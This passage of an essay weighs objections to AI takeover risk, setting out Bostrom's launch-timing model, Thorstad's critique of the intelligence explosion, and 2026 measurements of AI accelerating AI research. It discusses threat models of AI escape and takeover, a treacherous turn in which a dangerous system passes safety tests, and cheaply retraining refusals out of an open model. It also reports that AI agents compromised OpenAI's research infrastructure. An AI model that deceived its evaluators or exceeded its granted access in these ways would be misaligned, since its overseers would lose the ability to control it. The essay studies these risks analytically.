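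Cegłowski's own opening example supports investigating the risk. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and calculated that it could not. As he says, they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI.

Only some of the other famous dismissals contain an argument. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared the worry to a fear of overpopulation on Mars, meaning that the problem is possible but too remote for anyone to work on usefully yet. That is a claim about timing, and it could turn out to be wrong. Etzioni's phrase "Frankenstein complex" describes the people who worry but gives no reason to think they are mistaken.

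A newer complaint, made by Sinha (2026) in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, is that panic over rogue machine minds and utopian hype both rely on "broken metaphors", which direct public concern at the wrong things and derail lawmaking. The essay appeared in September 2026, shortly after President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. That month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had also resigned publicly, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By Sinha's count, safety fears have taken over the debate about AI at least once a year since an open letter in 2023 called for a pause. Repeated alarms are a good reason to distrust people who keep naming early dates, but they are little evidence about a danger that would come only from systems more capable than today's. The argument for the scenario also doesn't need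 the metaphors, since Carlsmith's six claims are about what systems can do and what people have reason to build.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor offer a much more developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal in the way electricity is normal. They expect it to transform society, but over decades and under human control. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

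Their case begins with the delay between an invention and its effects. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. People then have to learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws have to change. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and progress at one stage doesn't remove the limits at the next.

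Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, its benefits barely showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from installing electric motors alone, and saw large gains only after they rebuilt their factories around production lines and adopted new ways of organising, hiring and training workers.

AI has a similar gap. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any human within hours. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, since better cars could gather better data, but this took over two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similarly slow progress wherever errors have serious consequences or the necessary knowledge is not written down. Even an AI that did brilliant research would have to wait for drug trials,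 and societies will probably not allow rapid experiments on people.

Narayanan and Kapoor connect this economic argument to Bostrom's scenario by separating capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another of those tools, so they argue that it should be compared with people who use AI.

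On this view, a loss of control takes two steps. Increasingly capable AI systems first gain great power, and that power then escapes human control. Bostrom and his allies expect the first step and try to make powerful systems safe by giving them the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor want to block the first step by limiting what AI systems can do in the world, whatever their goals. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthrough.

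Narayanan and Kapoor also make a testable prediction. Machines far outperform people at chess, which rewards fast calculation, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like that. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly those working in teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario about the imminent arrival of superintelligence, replied that evolution never selected people for skill at forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had meant people using tools, not unaided brains. They argued that better polls and software improve human forecasts too, and that the remaining error is mostly due to chance.

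The prediction about persuasion is narrow. It would be harder to believe if a machine beat professionals at raising money for charity, but that would not refute it, since donors may be glad to give. A machine trying to take power also would not have to persuade people in general, because a few careless or disloyal employees in the right places might be enough.

### Where the speed limits apply

Slow adoption is good evidence about AI that people choose to use. Doctors, for example, face malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

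None of this would slow down a machine that had copied itself onto stolen computers, because it would act without anyone's permission. A developer can also use a system in its own research before any customers adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor place the risks mainly in deployment rather than development, but a system inside its developer's own network may already have enough access to do harm. Physical limits would still slow such a system, because building factories and running laboratory experiments take time whoever is in charge. The philosopher David Thorstad also questions whether AI could keep improving itself at the speed Bostrom describes.

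*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, finds a gap in the argument from history. AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, as electricity's did, but that doesn't show that the later effects will be gradual too.

Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about the conditions their view depends on. In the 2025 guide they argued that self-improving AI would not lead to superintelligence, because a better design can't remove obstacles in the outside world. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through self-improvement. He took the possibility seriously but was not very worried about it.

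In November 2026 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improving AI. They expect capabilities to keep rising quickly. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, which has improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

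The normal-technology view is a weaker dismissal than its name suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome, give no probabilities, and decline to say what comes after the world they describe. Bostrom gave no date, so his scenario could belong to that later period. They also want societies to build resilience, the capacity to absorb many kinds of shocks, and some of the measures that would provide it could appear in a contingency plan for a rogue AI.

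### What events have overtaken

Several of Cegłowski's objections rested on the AI of 2016. He imagined a machine that sat on a server and could act only by talking to people. *6/4* (2026), a newsletter on recursive self-improvement, reports that by June 2026 leading models could complete hours-long software tasks without help, had solved open problems in mathematics, and showed early signs of improving themselves. A system that can write and run programs for hours can act without persuading people to act for it.

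Cegłowski's "argument from childhood" has fared worse. He pointed out that cleverer animals take longer to grow up, and expected that people would have to look after a young AI for decades. But developers train language models in months, on enormous quantities of text. His remaining point, about self-driving cars, is that some skills come only from slow experience in the world.

Cegłowski was partly right about how AI would advance. He said success came from training fairly simple networks on huge amounts of data, and that nobody could improve those networks afterwards except by retraining them. Training is still central, and trained networks are still hard to understand. But he concluded that a machine could not improve itself, just as no surgeon can become better by operating on the part of his own brain that is good at surgery. An AI can instead work on a successor, as its human developers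 do, by writing better training programs and testing the results. The rejected papers suggest that AI agents could not yet do all of that work alone, though they could do much more of it than he expected.

Ng's comparison with Mars is less convincing now for a similar reason. It made sense when nobody could say what a dangerous AI would look like or study anything resembling one. Researchers can now run experiments on capable systems, which also weakens Cegłowski's 2016 charge that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". It is less clear whether experiments on today's systems reveal much about a superintelligence.

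Other objections don't depend on how capable AI is. Intelligence doesn't guarantee power, machines may have motives that nobody has imagined, and suppliers, laws and laboratories would slow down even a very capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone doubt their view, and that the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 should not have persuaded anyone of it. That is consistent, but it means that evidence against them would have to come from something other than test scores, such as sudden changes across the economy or an AI that gained real power despite the barriers. So far adoption looks much as they said it would. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, published in the newsletter How to Think About Technology in November 2026, described people taking up AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

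### Danger without a rogue machine

Nielsen thinks that arguments about whether a machine would turn on its makers have misled both sides. People are used to controlling their tools, so many find a rogue AI hard to believe in and therefore dismiss the existential risk altogether. He mentions the psychologist Steven Pinker, who sympathises with other worries about existential risk but is irritated by the paperclip example. Without ruling out a rogue AI, Nielsen argues that a superintelligence would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, and that this alone might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

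Nielsen's main example is a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligence to help it make a deadly virus. One real doomsday cult, Aum Shinrikyo, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained scientists, and police found enough of the nerve agent sarin in its possession to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens. The cult wanted to do worse but lacked the competence, which Nielsen fears AI would supply.

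Nielsen expects some developers to train their systems to refuse dangerous requests and others not to, because armies, open-source groups and people who want an AI without restrictions will draw the line in different places. Refusals are also cheap to remove. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model and made it far more helpful with dangerous biology. Nielsen also suspects that alignment research makes matters worse, because well-behaved products sell better, which speeds up the race to build stronger systems.

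The example draws on Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", published in 2019. In Nielsen's version, there may be a cheap and simple technology that could kill nearly everyone, which he calls a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one. One person can start a fire that does a billion dollars of damage, yet people who doubt that such a technology could exist often assume that great destruction takes great effort.

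The strongest view opposing Nielsen's is that institutions can respond to problems as they arise. They would control laboratory equipment, screen orders for dangerous genetic material, and use AI for defence as well. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience takes this approach. Nielsen agrees that it has worked for thousands of inventions and will keep working in the short term, but he doubts that it will work if AI produces dangerous technologies faster than institutions can adapt. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

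None of this makes Bostrom's scenario more likely. Nielsen admits that arguments about superintelligence still rely on very simple models, as arguments about global warming did in the early twentieth century, when leading scientists reached opposite conclusions. He also assumes that someone will eventually build a superintelligence, so his reply is less persuasive to readers who think that impossible. But anyone who expects very capable AI and rejects only the idea that it would rebel still has a reason to plan. The plan would focus on who can get the most capable systems and the materials for a weapon, and it would be needed even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked.

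## Bostrom's later position: accept the risk and delay only briefly

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the danger seriously, unlike most people who dismiss his scenario, but still argues against a long delay. He asks when people alive today should want a superintelligence launched, given a probability of anywhere from 1 to 99 percent that it would kill everyone. For much of that range, his answer is within a few years.

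### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom argues that refusing to build a superintelligence would not keep people safe. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. He therefore rejects the comparison, sometimes made by people who want to stop AI development, with Russian roulette, which nobody has to play. Reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

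He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Superintelligence is the bypass operation, because Bostrom expects it to cure diseases and reverse ageing. Without the operation, the patient may live for some months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. The operation could kill the patient at once, but success would bring many more years in better health. It may make sense to wait for a more skilful surgeon, though not for too long.

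### Launch now or never

Bostrom first compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. He assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average without it. He also assumes that medicine developed with its help could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Life expectancy would then be roughly 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007).

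IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported in November that Bostrom expected advanced AI might eventually raise average life expectancy to between 1,200 and 1,400 years, and called the estimate theoretical. The figure in Bostrom's paper comes from an assumption about death rates, and the paper doesn't explain how medicine would achieve them.

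If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, life expectancy after the decision is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than the 40 years people have now as long as *x* is below about 97 percent, since a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years.

The general formula also allows for the quality of life. Launching is better if

*x* < 1 − (*q₀* × *m₁*) / (*q₁* × *m₀*)

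where *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q₀* and *q₁* are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life after the launch were twice as good, the threshold would rise from 97 to nearly 99 percent.

The length of life matters much more. Suppose superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing cannot be stopped. Life expectancy then rises from 40 to 60 years, and the threshold falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore depends on a very large medical success. But even 33 percent is far above Carlsmith's estimate of the danger, so someone who accepted that estimate and cared only about life expectancy would still choose to launch.

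### When to launch

Few people want to choose between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. One launched in ten years, after more research, might be safer, so Bostrom builds a second model in which the risk of a launch falls by a fixed proportion each year. During the delay, people die at a rate of 2.5 percent a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 40 years.

Suppose a launch today has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and research reduces that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it from 50 to 45 percent, a gain of 5 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people die during the year, and each of them loses a 50 percent chance of a very long life. That is an average loss of 1.25 points, which is less than the gain, so the wait is worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year of research removes less of it. After 9.4 years, with the risk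 at about 19 percent, waiting longer loses more than it gains.

If research reduces the risk by only 1 percent a year, the first year of waiting gains half a point and loses 1.25, so under this model it is better to launch at once, even with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. If research reduces the risk by 90 percent a year, waiting is very valuable at first, but in less than two years the risk falls to about 1 percent and little is left to gain. Both very slow and very fast safety progress therefore favour an early launch. The best delay is longest at intermediate rates of progress, when research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but slow enough to take years.

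Bostrom's formula for the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

where *p₀* is the risk of a launch today and *r* is the continuous rate at which research reduces it. If the result is negative, the best delay is zero. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk of a launch today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
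|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31.4 years | 15.5 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

If the risk is above 97 percent and research does nothing to reduce it, the best choice is never to launch.

The model probably makes short delays look more harmful than they are. A death rate of 2.5 percent would mean about 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but 170,000 deaths a day come to only 62 million a year. At that lower rate, with research reducing the risk by a tenth each year, waiting would remain worthwhile until the risk fell to about 6 percent instead of 19. The death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged, so the true threshold lies between the two, but the delays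 in the table would still generally be longer.

### Impatience, quality and caution

Bostrom then tests how much the answer changes for people who care less about the distant future. He represents this with a discount rate, usually 3 percent a year, at which a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as a year today. Discounting shrinks the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33, and the 40 years to about 18. In the choice between now and never, the threshold drops from 97 to 44 percent.

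Discounting also lengthens the best delay. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. But if life after a successful launch is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. When research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, the best delay varies less. It is 9.4 years in the basic model, 11.3 with discounting, and 6.7 with both discounting and the better life.

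Even an extremely good future would not always justify launching at once, because a better future also means a greater loss if the launch goes wrong. With discounting and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, waiting is better whenever the risk is above about 34 percent, however good life would be afterwards.

Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. To account for this caution, he adds a standard formula from health economics in which each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, so doubling a lifespan makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin toss. But with 1,400 years on offer and no discounting, the same person would accept a risk of up to 93 percent if the choice were between superintelligence now and never. In the earlier example, this caution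 lengthens the best delay from 6.7 years to a little over eight.

### Why the pause should come late

The calculations so far assume that somebody could launch a superintelligence today and that safety research always advances at the same speed. In a more realistic model, Bostrom separates the time before anyone can build the system from any pause after it is ready. Until the system is ready, researchers can study only weaker ones. During a pause, they can examine the system itself, run it under restrictions and use it to help with safety research. He expects this to produce a burst of progress, a "safety windfall", which fades as researchers solve the easier problems.

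In Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause often lasts months or a few years because the risk falls more slowly as the pause goes on. It falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first weeks or months, 25 percent for about a year after that, 5 or 10 percent for several more years, and finally 2 percent. With 3 percent discounting, a life twice as good after launch, and no extra caution, waiting is worthwhile during the 25 percent stage as long as the risk is above about 12 percent. Once the rate slows to 5 percent, the risk must be above about 37 percent to justify waiting.

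Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios he would even speed up development to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner.

He also considers what happens if nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The risk starts at one of seven equally likely values from 1 to 99 percent, and researchers run a new test each time their work has reduced it by another fifth. The chance that the system fails a test equals its current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40 percent. A pass would lower the estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure would raise it to about 64. Letting the test results decide the launch date is then better than fixing one in advance.

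The model's weak point is its assumption that dangerous systems fail more tests. In a treacherous turn, the most dangerous system would pass them because it understood what its makers wanted to see. The model also assumes that all the danger comes at launch, although a superintelligence might escape while researchers were studying it. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single launch, only a gradual increase in use, and expects his main points to still hold. But if access to the finished system is dangerous, pausing after it is built is much less safe than pausing before.

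### Whose life expectancy

An average also hides differences between people. Suppose research reduces the risk by a tenth each year. By the basic timing formula, someone who expects to live five more years should want a launch as soon as the risk is below about 65 percent, while someone who expects to live another 60 should wait until it is about 13 percent. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable generally have more reason to want an early launch. If a government gives extra weight to the worst off, as some ethical theories recommend, the best date for everyone moves earlier.

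Bostrom considers the contrary view that about seventy years is a full life and further years add little. On that view, the young have much more to lose from a failed launch than the old have to gain from a successful one, so the best delay is considerably longer. He thinks people hold this view mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

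The best time to launch superintelligence also depends on whether medicine can extend life without it. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom says, waiting 50 years to launch more safely might lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years would now. Critics in the online discussion of the paper wanted him to estimate the chance of such a breakthrough, since the case for hurrying depends on having no other way to save the people now dying. Bostrom agreed that longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but said progress so far had been slow.

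### Who counts, and who consents

Bostrom bases his calculations on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. If everyone died, the loss would be only the years those people would have lived. He states this limit and leaves future generations for later work. He also notes that he showed in 2003 that very long delays could be justified if they reduced existential risk and future generations counted too.

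In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this limit a "deniability clause". If anyone objects that the paper's advice is reckless, he argues, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Häggström considers Bostrom one of the main influences on his own thinking about AI, but writes that the thought of the paper reaching policymakers gives him nightmares. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis first, when the other analysis may never appear.

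Bostrom answered in the online discussion that he does not regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible ethical view, and that philosophers can usefully study one part at a time. He also argued that governments in practice spend far more on their living citizens than on distant generations. One critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction as long as everyone now alive does well.

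Even a small concession to future generations would justify a much longer delay. Another reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for their descendants' sake. If a 50 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, this concession moves the launch from 9.4 years away to nearly 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19 to about 6 percent. A person who cares mostly about the living could therefore reject Bostrom's short delays without accepting the larger claims about trillions of future lives.

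Häggström also objects that people care about more than their own years of life. Many want their grandchildren to grow up or humanity to continue. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the young care about their parents and the old care about their grandchildren. That argument applies only to people who are already alive. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

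Häggström finds the absence of any discussion of consent even worse. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a company that launches a superintelligence makes the decision for everyone. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree, but not every person, since that requirement would amount to a ban. The lack of consent is a serious gap in the surgery comparison, even if all of Bostrom's numbers are right. A delay also affects people who never agreed to it, but people can end it if they change their minds.

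Another problem is that the model averages outcomes across people. Bostrom says that "doom" in his model can mean the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, killing 97 percent of people so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would be about as good as leaving everyone with 40 years, though hardly anyone would find the two equally acceptable.

The model also counts only deaths as failure. Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so he concludes that the tolerable probability of misalignment could be above 97 percent, perhaps as high as 100. But his scenario can end in permanent subjugation. The formulas could represent this as a lower quality of life, but not as a life worse than death, because they allow only positive values for quality. They also give no value to humanity's control over its future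 in itself.

### What has changed since 2014

Long before 2026, in the abstract of his 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, Bostrom said he would discuss whether people should speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. As Häggström acknowledges, Bostrom has not withdrawn his view that superintelligence could plausibly cause human extinction. Häggström was surprised by the later paper's attention to people alive today, since Bostrom's earlier work had helped to found longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future matter enormously. The later paper shows a change of emphasis more clearly than a change of belief about the danger.

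The paper does not support dismissing the scenario. Bostrom recommends a late pause and safety tests, and neither would have any benefit if the risk were zero. The pause is useful only because there is a danger that he thinks research could reduce.

He is equally opposed to a permanent ban, and lists many ways even a temporary one could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later calls for caution, or move the work to military projects and less careful countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a ban, so AI might advance dangerously fast once the ban ended. A short ban could also become permanent. Bostrom does not estimate how likely these outcomes are. He accepts that a campaign for a pause might do some good even if it failed, for instance by increasing funding for safety research.

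Bostrom disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares partly about the numbers that go into the model. They consider disaster almost certain. If the risk starts at 99 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the basic timing formula gives a delay of about 35 years, or about 58 if the risk falls by only 0.1 percent a year. He notes that they too seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait.

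Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its head start to take extra precautions. This needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but he thinks current leads are only a few months. If American and Chinese projects were level, he suggests, both countries might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI centres were idle. Such an agreement would take time to reach, so governments that wanted the option of a late pause would have to start negotiating before the system was ready.

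## Whether an AI could gain decisive power before people could respond

A late pause, a treaty with inspections or an emergency shutdown can help only if people have time to use it. That time depends on how quickly AI goes from being useful to being able to overpower people, and on how much of the world a very capable system could control. Bostrom thought the rise to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and a few years. Critics doubt that anything could grow so fast for so long, and some doubt that even a superintelligence could defeat eight billion people.

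### How much growth an explosion needs

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) begins with how much growth the hypothesis claims. Defenders of an intelligence explosion often imagine a machine hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than a person. If intelligence grew by 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take 20 years. In the model in Bostrom's book, it takes less than 18 months.

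The model is a fraction:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort that each further improvement takes. Bostrom assumes that once the AI does most of the work on itself, optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. He also assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. A system twice as intelligent then puts in twice the effort and needs half as much for each improvement, so it improves four times as fast, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. Intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Nothing real can become infinite, so the model must fail at some point, and Thorstad thinks it fails early.

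### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad first argues that sustained growth of this kind would be so unusual that people should believe in it only on very strong evidence, and that a period of rapid progress is not enough. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. But growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations expected the total to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

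He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady pace between 1971 and 2014, but only because the research effort behind them grew 18-fold. AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries would already have been made.

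Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Better AI hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

Growth also runs into physical limits. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if too much energy passes through them, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

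Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

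This last argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. In a long chess match, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points as the opponent, and a player rated 800 above should score about a hundred times as many. The odds of winning therefore rise exponentially as the rating rises linearly, and in a struggle for power those odds matter more than units of intelligence.

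Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not be a serious obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. His five reasons are therefore strong grounds for doubting a thousandfold increase in intelligence but much weaker grounds for doubting a tenfold one, and nobody knows how large an increase an AI would need to take over.

### The arguments he rejects

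David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, so each generation of AI could improve on the last by at least as much as before. As evidence, he cited the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who he thought was able to design a computer, when an average person would have designed nothing important, because of a fairly small difference in ability. Thorstad replies that a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence of what would happen after many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines, so intelligence and design skill are not the same thing.

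Bostrom gave five reasons why improvements might stay easy. Engineers could simplify a working computer emulation of a brain, give a system far more to read, or run it on more hardware. Thorstad finds these three plausible but sees no reason why they should produce a superintelligence. He notes, for example, that humanity already has the Library of Congress, which has improved our abilities only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might be enough, or that an AI's general reasoning might become good enough to take over the work of improving it. Thorstad thinks these two suggestions merely restate the hope that an intelligence explosion will happen.

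The weakest part of Bostrom's case is his evidence that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, falls. He supposed that computer systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, but the effort put into chip research grew 18-fold. Without falling recalcitrance, intelligence in his model no longer becomes infinite in a finite time.

If growth is slower, competitors and governments have more time to react, and a single AI is less likely to dominate everyone else. Thorstad also thinks slower growth weakens the case for acting now, because safety methods designed for today's systems may not suit later ones, and future generations may be richer and better informed. The measurements made in 2026, two years after his paper, matter a great deal for this part of his argument.

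### A long middle range

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) share Kraus's doubt about Yudkowsky and Soares's single-attempt claim. They see no reason to expect AI to jump from powerless to unstoppable. They run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they begin by noting that their critics expect this work to destroy the world.

They point out that a great deal lies between those extremes. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in a similar position, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, while people find and correct faults. They make the same point about genetic engineering. If parents made each generation somewhat more intelligent than the last, their descendants might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but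 people would have had many chances to notice problems before then.

Their evidence from AI itself is that OpenAI's language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The company released models, saw what went wrong and fixed it in later versions, without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment.

Events in the summer of 2026 fit this account fairly well. In July OpenAI discovered that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. In August, after early signs that its model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, it required Astra to run in a more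 secure environment. Astra-class models' share of the computing power OpenAI was tracking fell by 59 percent in a week, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power, so the total amount of work hardly changed.

People saw a fault and responded, but the response took weeks, and most of the freed computing power went straight into other training and experiments. How much this kind of correction can achieve depends on how long the middle range lasts and whether faults stay visible. Microsoft is a poor guide to either, because its abilities do not double every few months and it consists of people, any of whom can refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

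### What the measurements of 2026 show

If AI is beginning to improve itself, the effects should appear first inside the companies that build it. Several groups tried to measure them in 2026.

OpenAI measured how much its own researchers used AI agents. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' total working time. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Their success rates had generally risen since January. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of research would probably not rise as fast as these figures, because the work AI can't do takes up a growing share of the researchers' effort.

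*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published in November. Without human help, agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. These rates depend on which tasks researchers chose to hand over. Researchers who gain confidence in the agents may give them harder work, which lowers the rate, while those who learn to avoid the agents' weaknesses raise it. The figures also don't measure how much each finished task contributed to a better model.

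Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested a different skill, choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. They wrote eight new AI research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and defending models against hostile prompts. The AI being tested proposed experiments, and a second AI, the same in every test, coded and ran them, so the first AI's coding skill made no difference. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, who worked with the same coding AI and the same limit of 40 hours on one advanced chip. The standard for each problem was the best human attempt.

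The main measure is computing time. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain score and the AI needs 20, the AI is twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Because there were only eight problems, the margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

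Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration when they compared final scores and ignored computing time. Scores relative to the experts had doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Recent models had become much quicker at reaching a good result, while the quality of their best results rose at the old rate. The added speed is still useful to a company short of chips, but an intelligence explosion would also need AI to find improvements that human researchers would not. The problems were also deliberately easy to check and quick to give feedback, unlike much real research.

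The broadest evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. METR examined internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

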